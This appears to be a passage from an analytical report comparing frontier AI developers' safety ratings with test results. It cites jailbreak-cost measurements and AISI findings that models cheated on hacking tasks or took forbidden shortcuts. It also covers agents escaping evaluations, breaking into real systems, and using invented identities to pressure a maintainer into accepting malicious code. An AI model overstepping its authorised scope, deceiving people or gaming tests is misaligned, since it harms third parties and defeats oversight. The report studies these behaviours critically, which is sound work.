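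*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives two figures for the overall peer ceiling, 54% in its summary and 51% in its results. The 54% figure is correct. The 51% figure uses OpenAI's score of 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation. Combining the best score on each criterion raises that ceiling to 39%, as in the summary, and the overall ceiling to 54%.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
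|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points |

The overall ceiling is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. Some company has already written each of these provisions, so it is hard to argue that the others can't. This reasoning is most convincing for governance, where the gap is largest and where banks and nuclear operators have used similar arrangements for years. For example, G42 has a management committee dedicated to AI risk, while Anthropic scores 0% on that criterion. Competition may explain why a company won't promise to pause while its rivals continue, but it is a much weaker explanation for not setting up a committee. The ceiling is low in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods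 for measuring these risks.

One reason not to rely too heavily on the ceiling is that the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria comes from a company outside the five frontier developers. Such a company may find it easy to make ambitious promises because it doesn't expect to build a model dangerous enough to test them.

SaferAI discloses that it also helped to write G42's framework. G42 finished third overall and received the highest score on several criteria, which is unsurprising for a framework that its assessors helped to draft. However, based on the published scores and weights, removing G42 would lower the ceiling by only about one and a half points.

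The ceiling can also understate what is feasible, because it reflects only the best that companies have chosen to write so far. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so that criterion adds nothing to the ceiling, even though any company could make such a promise.

### Promises, conduct and quality

A SaferAI score measures a company's written commitments, not whether the company keeps them. The researchers give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. xAI nevertheless ties for the highest score, 75%, on the criterion for reporting its risks to the public.

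The opposite error is also possible, because a company may do more than it writes down. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that review safety decisions. The next version replaced the names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and the company's score for having people who advise and challenge management fell. The councils may have kept working as before. SaferAI says companies should document these things publicly, which is reasonable if the purpose is to hold them to account. But the missing names are weaker evidence of how dangerous a company is.

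The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. A company can earn credit for defining the level of ability at which it will add protections, even if it sets that level so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can also earn credit for hiring an auditor, even if the auditor lacks the expertise to find problems.

Written commitments still deserve some weight. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates its own framework. That is a small sum for such a company, but it gives a firm promise some force that an internal habit lacks. The law also gives lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will", so a vague framework could reflect legal caution as well as lax practice.

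Some frameworks have become vaguer. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it may do so. Google DeepMind removed a numerical benchmark from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Neither company explained these changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies became less careful or only less willing to make written commitments.

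### Which version of a framework the scores describe

Comparing SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, with its later ones is misleading. The first ratings drew on everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers, while the later ones use only its safety framework. A company's score may therefore have fallen even if its practices didn't change. SaferAI narrowed the evidence because a research paper may describe something a company did only once, and because companies that publish a great deal had an advantage over those that don't.

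Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because it rates version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Version 2.2 still contained a form of the pledge to pause, which Williams and Freund note dates from the original policy. That pledge earned 50% on SaferAI's criterion for halting development, which makes up 3.25% of the overall score. If the new policy scored zero on that criterion and the same on all the others, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 percentage points and fall below OpenAI's 33%.

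Anthropic also added rules on how it selects outside reviewers for its Risk Reports and what access they receive, which could raise its scores for external checks. OpenAI's position may have changed too, since the Future of Life Institute lists it, with Google DeepMind and Meta, among the companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

The institute also reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and that all five frontier companies have published or revised fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The March 2026 study examines documents from 2025 in detail. The larger gaps it found between companies, such as the one between Anthropic and xAI on risk treatment, are a reasonable starting point for a comparison, but a developer should check them against the newer ratings before citing them against its rivals.

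## Checking the ratings against safeguards and conduct

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Anyone who pays for access to a model can check some of this by trying to get past its safeguards. How models behave when they work on their own is harder to observe, but in 2026 independent testers published several studies of it, and a series of incidents added evidence from outside the laboratory.

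### The cost of defeating safeguards

In July 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of flagship models from four companies. The researchers ran the same attacks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works reliably across a whole subject, not just on a single question.

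The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed. The other half were less technical and had an obviously harmful purpose. The researchers then assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from known building blocks. A program made 1,000 by combining the blocks at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) designed the other 500.

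The researchers eliminated weak candidates in stages because trying every candidate on every request would have cost too much. A candidate first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted a candidate as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
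|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The attacker's skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random candidates worked against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The dollar estimates assume random search, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less.

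The cost estimates also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would actually cost. The figure of over $14,000 is a lower bound. The researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak of this kind, if one exists, would cost at least that much. They give the same bound wherever they found no such jailbreak, so we can't use it to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the stronger safeguards.

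The models ranked in the same order under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried, but the gap was not always hundredfold, because its size depends on how the attacker spends money. For an attacker who tests every candidate fully instead of discarding weak ones early, the researchers estimated that a universal jailbreak costs between $719 and $954 on Grok, depending on the area, and between about $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini. The highest Gemini figure, for cyberattacks, is a little under half the lower bound for Claude and GPT.

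The ranking also does not hold in biology, an important area, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert found none there for Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every area, which contradicts the technical report. However, the automated grader that judged the models' answers missed a third of the real successes in biology, its worst result in any area, so some jailbreaks may have gone unnoticed.

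The study also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to a model's responses and can work well against strong defences. The researchers judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would have helped someone build a weapon. Test conditions also differed slightly between models. In the first screening, Claude and GPT ran at a lower reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to break, than the other two, and the maximum answer length varied by model. Neither difference is likely to explain why the researchers found hundreds of jailbreaks for two models and none for the others.

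### How far the measurements match the documents

| Company | Overall AI Safety Index score (out of 4.3) | SaferAI score for misuse safeguards | Cost of a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 40% | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 40% | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 40% | $278 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 19% | $58 |

The ratings and the measurements agree for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but not for Google. Google's framework gets the same SaferAI score for misuse safeguards as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and the company's index score is much closer to theirs than to xAI's. However, Google's model was far easier to break than either of theirs.

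A likely explanation for the mismatch with the index is that a company can have a reasonable policy and a fairly open testing programme and still release a product with weak safeguards. A change of model doesn't explain the mismatch, because the institute's reviewers also graded Google on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The institute's own evidence contained an earlier sign of this weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results for HarmBench, one of the benchmark's five tests. OpenAI scored 0.98 and Anthropic 0.92, but Google scored 0.65 and xAI 0.40. Google did much better on the other four tests, which raised its average to 0.91. The institute's reviewers see benchmark results like these, so the index and the measurements are not fully independent, and some agreement between them is to be expected.

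Two other comparisons broadly fit FAR.AI's results. The security company F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own security ranking (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, 2026). *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation, while Google's Gemini had become worse. That study also comes from FAR.AI and shares some of the leaderboard's researchers, so it adds less than an independent study would.

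### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A model meets it if none of the known or easily discovered jailbreaks that the standard covers can reliably extract practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 do not meet the standard, based on the July results.

FAR.AI set its minimum standard at a level companies can reach with defences that their peers already run and have described publicly, such as filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. SaferAI's peer ceiling is based on a similar idea, but FAR.AI bases its minimum on working defences rather than written promises, and then tests the product.

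Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July, so their rivals had about a year to do something similar. This matters to the replacement argument because it leaves those rivals fewer excuses for a poor result. FAR.AI goes further in its announcement and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology", which may be slightly overstated. By FAR.AI's own account, the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that started today might not catch up immediately.

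FAR.AI acknowledges that meeting the standard doesn't make a model safe. The standard also doesn't measure how much an attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a way to measure this for cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, range of uses, ease of use and ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it provides nothing that existing models or tools don't already offer. The same jailbreak could therefore score lower in a later year just because rival tools had improved. The forum was still taking comments in late 2026 and advised against relying on the draft.

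### How models behave without an attacker

A model that refuses every request to help with terrorism can still break rules on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this kind of rule-breaking in July 2026. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks in simulated environments, with rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to a goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor checked their reasoning and actions, and AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it may have missed some cases.

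All five models cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models, but the differences are modest. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, and the other models' percentages are consistent with 475 runs each. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, though probably not the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview.

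AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. It concluded that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, substantially affect how often models cheat. A model's cheating rate is therefore some evidence about its developer's practice. But asking the models is a poor way to measure this, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

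Later in 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers more developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without really doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

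OpenAI did better than Anthropic this time, in a test of newer models on different tasks. Google's position varied even more between tests. Its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Both of the leading companies in the AI Safety Index do well on reward hacking, but these tests don't show that either is consistently better, and they don't support a single score for Google's behaviour.

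### Unauthorised actions in 2026

The behaviour that AISI measured also affected real organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises several of the best-documented cases:

- In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations.
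- Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the internet.
- In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed files that were not public.

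The Hugging Face case also showed that strict safeguards can hinder defenders. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), when the company tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, the models' guardrails interfered. The company used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 instead. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure this kind of obstruction.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing, during 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

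In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The difference looks bad for Anthropic, but a few unlucky events could account for much of it, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts that later agents found and used. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without going out of bounds. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed, and AISI accepts that clearer instructions might have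 helped.

AISI then studied this type of behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra occasionally attacked even after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out such attacks. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. AISI again ran the models with the classifiers off, and warns that they may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

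The two later models both come from OpenAI, yet one completed these attacks more than four times as often as the other. A single score per company cannot capture this difference. If OpenAI were a developer's likely replacement, it would matter a good deal which OpenAI model the developer's customers moved to.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be correct, since the tests were different. Socket notes that OpenAI left the unfavourable outside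 findings out of its launch announcement, though OpenAI did describe them in the system card.

### Why incident counts cannot rank developers

These incidents don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most dangerous developers, because the number of published incidents also depends on how many tests a developer runs and how many incidents it notices and publishes. Suppose a careful company runs 1,000 risky tests and its agents go out of bounds in 1% of them, which makes 10 incidents. It notices and publishes eight. A careless company runs 200 tests and its agents go out of bounds in 5% of them, which also makes 10 incidents, but it notices and publishes only two. The careful company has four times as many published incidents, although its agents misbehave one fifth as often.

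Developers differ widely in how much outside testing their models get. OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI test their models with some protections off, which is when an agent is most likely to cause trouble. The AI Safety Index found no outside testers for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, and models that outsiders don't test before release cannot add to the number of incidents found in such tests.

Capability matters too, because a model needs hacking skill to break into a network. In another AISI test, agents had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol could have tried just as hard to break into a similar real network without causing an incident. AISI's finding that capability doesn't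 predict cheating applies to attempts, not to whether they succeed or how much damage they do.

Someone also has to detect an incident before it can be counted. AISI discovered its own through general security monitoring, because it had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself. It has since begun checking old evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation also disclosed incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models on the day AISI published its report. The public count rose that day because testers published their findings, but the actions dated from the previous month.

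Finally, incidents become public in different ways. Anthropic disclosed its own, while Hugging Face, the victim, first disclosed the breach that OpenAI's agents caused. If an agent tampers with a small organisation that never notices, the public learns of it only if the developer investigates and chooses to publish.

### What the incidents mean for the ratings

The incidents are direct evidence about one practice, containing models during testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation, and Anthropic's models reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Neither rating could have reflected these failures, because both ratings are based on older evidence.

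They also show that a high ranking does not mean a company is safe. The ratings never justified that reading, since both gave even Anthropic and OpenAI low scores on keeping AI under control. Agents that deceive strangers and break into other people's systems are roughly what readers should expect from companies with such low scores.

The incidents are a reason to raise R_D, the risk from the developer, especially on the loss-of-control pathway, but they do not show that lower-rated companies are safer. A replacement that trained equally capable agents would face the same problem, so R_R may have to rise as well. If the replacement also had weaker containment, the gap between the two could grow. The weakness seems to be widespread, since AISI, a government institute that specialises in this work, also failed to foresee what its agents would do with internet access.

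Comparing developers on this pathway requires rates from a shared test, with the same permissions and monitoring for every model. AISI's cheating rates come closest, but they cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, Meta or xAI. Gray Swan's results include Google and xAI, whose models exploited loopholes in at least half of the scenarios. Those results are a reason to expect worse behaviour from some possible replacements, but exploiting a loophole in a test is very different from attacking a real organisation.

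## Combining ratings that disagree

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both score Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute uses grade points up to 4.3 and SaferAI uses percentages, so the scores can't be averaged directly. An easier first step is to check whether both organisations rank the companies in the same order.

### Measuring agreement on order

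Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The first steps in calculating it are ranking the companies on each scale and squaring the difference between each company's two ranks.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Rank | SaferAI | Rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
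| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. For n companies, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

With five companies, this gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

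That is a close match, but it covers only five companies. Of the 120 ways to order them, five would match SaferAI's order at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 4% of the time.

The figure also depends on the edition of the index. SaferAI scored documents from 2025, so the December 2025 edition is arguably a fairer match than the July 2026 one. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute scored xAI at 1.17 and Meta at 1.10, which puts xAI fourth and Meta fifth. The squared differences in rank then add up to 6 and the correlation falls to 0.7. A random ranking would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The five companies were in the same order in the July 2025 edition, so it also gives 0.7.

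All of these results put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The order of the other three is much less certain.

### The same order with different distances

A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between ratings, which matters more than their order for estimating a practice gap. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 grade points on the index and by 1 percentage point in SaferAI's ratings. We can compare these leads by rescaling both sets of ratings so that xAI is at 0 and Anthropic is at 100. OpenAI's position on the index is then 100 × (2.28 − 0.65) / (2.66 − 0.65), or about 81.

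| Company | Position on the AI Safety Index | Position in SaferAI's overall ratings | Position in SaferAI's risk treatment ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI | 81 | 94 | 92 |
| Google DeepMind | 68 | 22 | 61 |
| Meta | 33 | 28 | 42 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index and SaferAI's overall ratings disagree most about Google DeepMind, which is about two thirds of the way from xAI to Anthropic on the index but less than a quarter of the way in SaferAI's ratings. A developer that expected Google to take over its work would calculate very different practice gaps from the two sources, even though their rankings have a correlation of 0.9.

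SaferAI's separate scores show that its ratings differ from the index's mostly over how Google describes its decision-making, and less over the protections Google promises. Google's framework scores 11% on risk governance, below xAI's 16%, and the two companies tie on risk identification and on risk analysis. Google is well ahead of xAI only on risk treatment, which covers the protections themselves. That is also the only dimension on which SaferAI ranks the companies in the same order as the index and gives Google a similar position.

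### Why the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Agreement between two ratings is more convincing if they could easily have disagreed. The Future of Life Institute relied partly on SaferAI for the safety frameworks domain of its rating, so their ratings share some material.

This direct overlap doesn't explain the matching order. If we drop the safety frameworks domain and average the letter grades for the other five, the companies stay in the same order, from about 2.5 for Anthropic to 0.3 for xAI. The reviewers also disagreed with SaferAI within the shared domain. They gave Google a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI rated Meta's framework slightly higher than Google's. Both companies revised their frameworks before the reviewers graded them, so newer documents may explain some of that difference.

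A more serious problem is that both ratings reward disclosure, so they can be wrong about a company in the same way, and averaging them doesn't remove a shared error.

Suppose each rater's score is typically 10 points away from the truth. If their errors are independent, the average of two raters is typically about 7 points away. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of two is about 9 points away, and even the average of 100 is nearly 8 points away, which is less accurate than two independent raters. These figures are invented, because nobody knows how strongly the real errors are correlated. A test of a product's safeguards therefore adds more to the comparison than another reading of the same company documents.

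### What other raters add

**AI Lab Watch** (2025) is a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that focuses on extreme risks. Its July 2025 version gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%. These scores have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the 2026 index and 0.7 with SaferAI's ratings.

The main conflict with SaferAI is over Meta. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, using a slightly different version of the scorecard, while SaferAI scored them at 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework is more explicit about how the company will model risks and monitor models after release, whereas Google's leaves more to the company's discretion.

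AI Lab Watch also counts what companies have done. Its largest category, testing models for dangerous capabilities, carries 27% of the weight. Google scored 29% in that category and Meta scored 1%, which accounts for nearly half of the gap between their overall scores. Safety research accounts for about another quarter. A company can do both kinds of work without promising either in its framework.

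Meta's 5% is probably out of date. It predates Muse Spark, which Meta had eight outside firms test, and Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. AI Lab Watch is also not fully independent of the index, since the Future of Life Institute uses the site's tracking of safety research in the index's existential safety domain.

Stein-Perlman has doubts about his own numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he writes that he mostly sees the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 100% or 50% would mean, a question that applies to all of these ratings. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave Google 20%, but they measure different things, so the match is a coincidence.

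**The UC Berkeley assessment** of April 2026 compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a set of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the assessment found "varying levels of alignment" and called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release. The article gives no scores, so it can't be used to measure the gaps. The assessment also leaves out xAI, the company furthest from the leaders on both main ratings.

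*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, using 100 indicators. Only ten of these are in the categories for risks and mitigations. Others cover subjects such as training data, water use and how a company organises its staff. One indicator covers whether a company discloses its measures against model theft, but a company can get credit for fully describing weak measures.

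The average score was about 41 out of 100. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14, tying for last place. Averaging these scores with the safety ratings would give disclosure even more weight. The scores are more useful for checking whether a company's safety rating might reflect openness instead of care.

Some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the AI Safety Index, for example, may come from publishing more. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to earn credit on every indicator where OpenAI did, except those on bug bounties and the policy for keeping and deleting data. Anthropic also earned credit on some indicators where OpenAI did not.

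But openness doesn't fully explain the AI Safety Index's grades. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, more than twice xAI's score, yet DeepSeek scores below xAI on the AI Safety Index. Effort also affects the transparency scores. Wan and colleagues, who had to gather the information on Anthropic and xAI themselves, found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher.

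### Testing the weights

A reader who cares about catastrophic risk might drop current harms and information sharing from the index's six domains, leaving risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. Anthropic's letter grades in these four domains convert to 2.3, 2.7, 1.3 and 3.0, which average about 2.33.

Letters alone underestimate the scores, but the published overall scores allow a correction. OpenAI's six letters add up to 12.6, but six times its overall score of 2.28 is about 13.7, so the letters hide about 1.1 points. The two dropped domains can account for at most 0.6 of those points. The rest must be in the four remaining domains, which raises OpenAI's average from 1.98 to somewhere between 2.09 and 2.25. The same calculation for the other companies gives these ranges:

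| Company | Published score, six domains | Four domains, from letters alone | Four domains, corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.33 | 2.33–2.50 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.98 | 2.09–2.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.75 | 1.75–1.85 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.30–1.49 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.47–0.73 |

The ranges don't overlap, so the change of weights doesn't affect the order. Each of the five companies has a letter grade at least as high as the next company's in every domain, so only a weighting that relied heavily on a tied domain, such as risk assessment, could change the order.

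Changing the weights has more effect on the distances. On four domains, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI could be from 0.07 to 0.41 points. Its lead over xAI is between 1.6 and 2.0 points, not far below the 2.01 on all six domains. On existential safety alone, Anthropic and OpenAI both get a D+. The institute says Anthropic leads in five domains, including this one, but its lead here must be smaller than the 0.4 points between a D+ and a C-.

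SaferAI's ranking is more sensitive to weights. Without the governance score, OpenAI averages 33% and Anthropic 29%. Neither rating therefore reliably shows which of the two is more careful, although both ratings put them well ahead of xAI under any reasonable weighting.

### Why one overall score misleads

Google DeepMind is 68% of the way from xAI to Anthropic on the index, 22% in SaferAI's ratings and 75% on AI Lab Watch. The average of 55% suggests it is about halfway between the two, but FAR.AI's jailbreak tests put it much nearer xAI.

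A low score on one kind of protection doesn't imply a low score on the others, so it helps to separate the evidence by risk pathway. The AI Lab Watch figures below are from July 2025.

| Pathway and evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse:** SaferAI, written safeguards | 40% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 19% |
| **Misuse:** AI Lab Watch, misuse prevention | 12% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
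| **Misuse:** FAR.AI, cost of a universal jailbreak | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 | $278 | Not tested | $58 |
| **Theft:** SaferAI, written security measures | 40% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| **Theft:** AI Lab Watch, preparation for extreme security | 3% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Loss of control:** SaferAI, assurance processes | 14% | 30% | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| **Loss of control:** AI Lab Watch, preventing scheming | 3% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
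| **Loss of control:** AI Safety Index, existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

Scheming here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Google has the highest scores for preventing scheming (8%) and for preparing to protect its models from the most capable thieves (5%). Both scores are very low, so Google had done slightly more than its rivals on problems that none of them had come close to solving.

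On misuse, Google matches the leaders in the documents but not in FAR.AI's tests. On theft, SaferAI's ratings place it between xAI and the two leaders, but there is no measurement to confirm this. On loss of control, the documents put it close to Anthropic and OpenAI, while Gray Swan's reward hacking results put it closer to xAI.

### A rule for combining the evidence

A usable comparison keeps these differences visible. It can follow four steps:

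1. Sort the evidence by risk pathway, and set aside scores that bear on none of them, such as those for disclosing water use.
2. Where a test has treated the companies alike, give it more weight than their written commitments. Limit the result to what the test covered. FAR.AI's large gap between Google and the leaders, for instance, does not extend to biology.
3. Treat ratings that rely on the same evidence as partial repeats, so that three readings of one document don't outvote a test.
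4. Report the lowest and highest plausible position on each pathway instead of an average. Leave a missing score blank, and widen the range to reflect the missing evidence.

This places Google close to xAI on the misuse that FAR.AI tested, between xAI and the leaders on theft, and anywhere from xAI's level to the leaders' on loss of control. The range for Anthropic's lead over xAI is well above zero on misuse, but on theft it depends entirely on what the companies have written. The range for the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI includes zero on all three pathways, so the evidence does not show that either is more careful.

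## Working out who would fill a developer's place

Whether Anthropic's presence lowers risk may depend on whether OpenAI or xAI would take over more of its work if it stopped. To predict that, we first have to decide what counts as stopping.

### Four ways to stop

| Event | What becomes available to others | Who is likely to fill the place |
|---|---|---|
| The company closes today | Its customers, staff and computing capacity, all at once | Existing rivals, limited by how much extra work they can handle |
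| Nobody ever founded it | The money and people it would have attracted | The founders' old employer, other existing companies, or a start-up that we can only imagine |
| It slows down for six months | Its position at the frontier, then some of its customers | Whichever rivals release better models in the meantime |
| It refuses one contract | One customer | Whichever supplier accepts the customer's terms |

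People who disagree about a developer are often thinking of different events. Anthropic argues in its policy against pausing while others go ahead. Such a pause is closest to the six-month slowdown. Someone who wishes Anthropic had never been founded could still accept that a pause today would achieve little.

### What others would take over

The "activity" in the formula includes several things, and different companies could pick up each of them.

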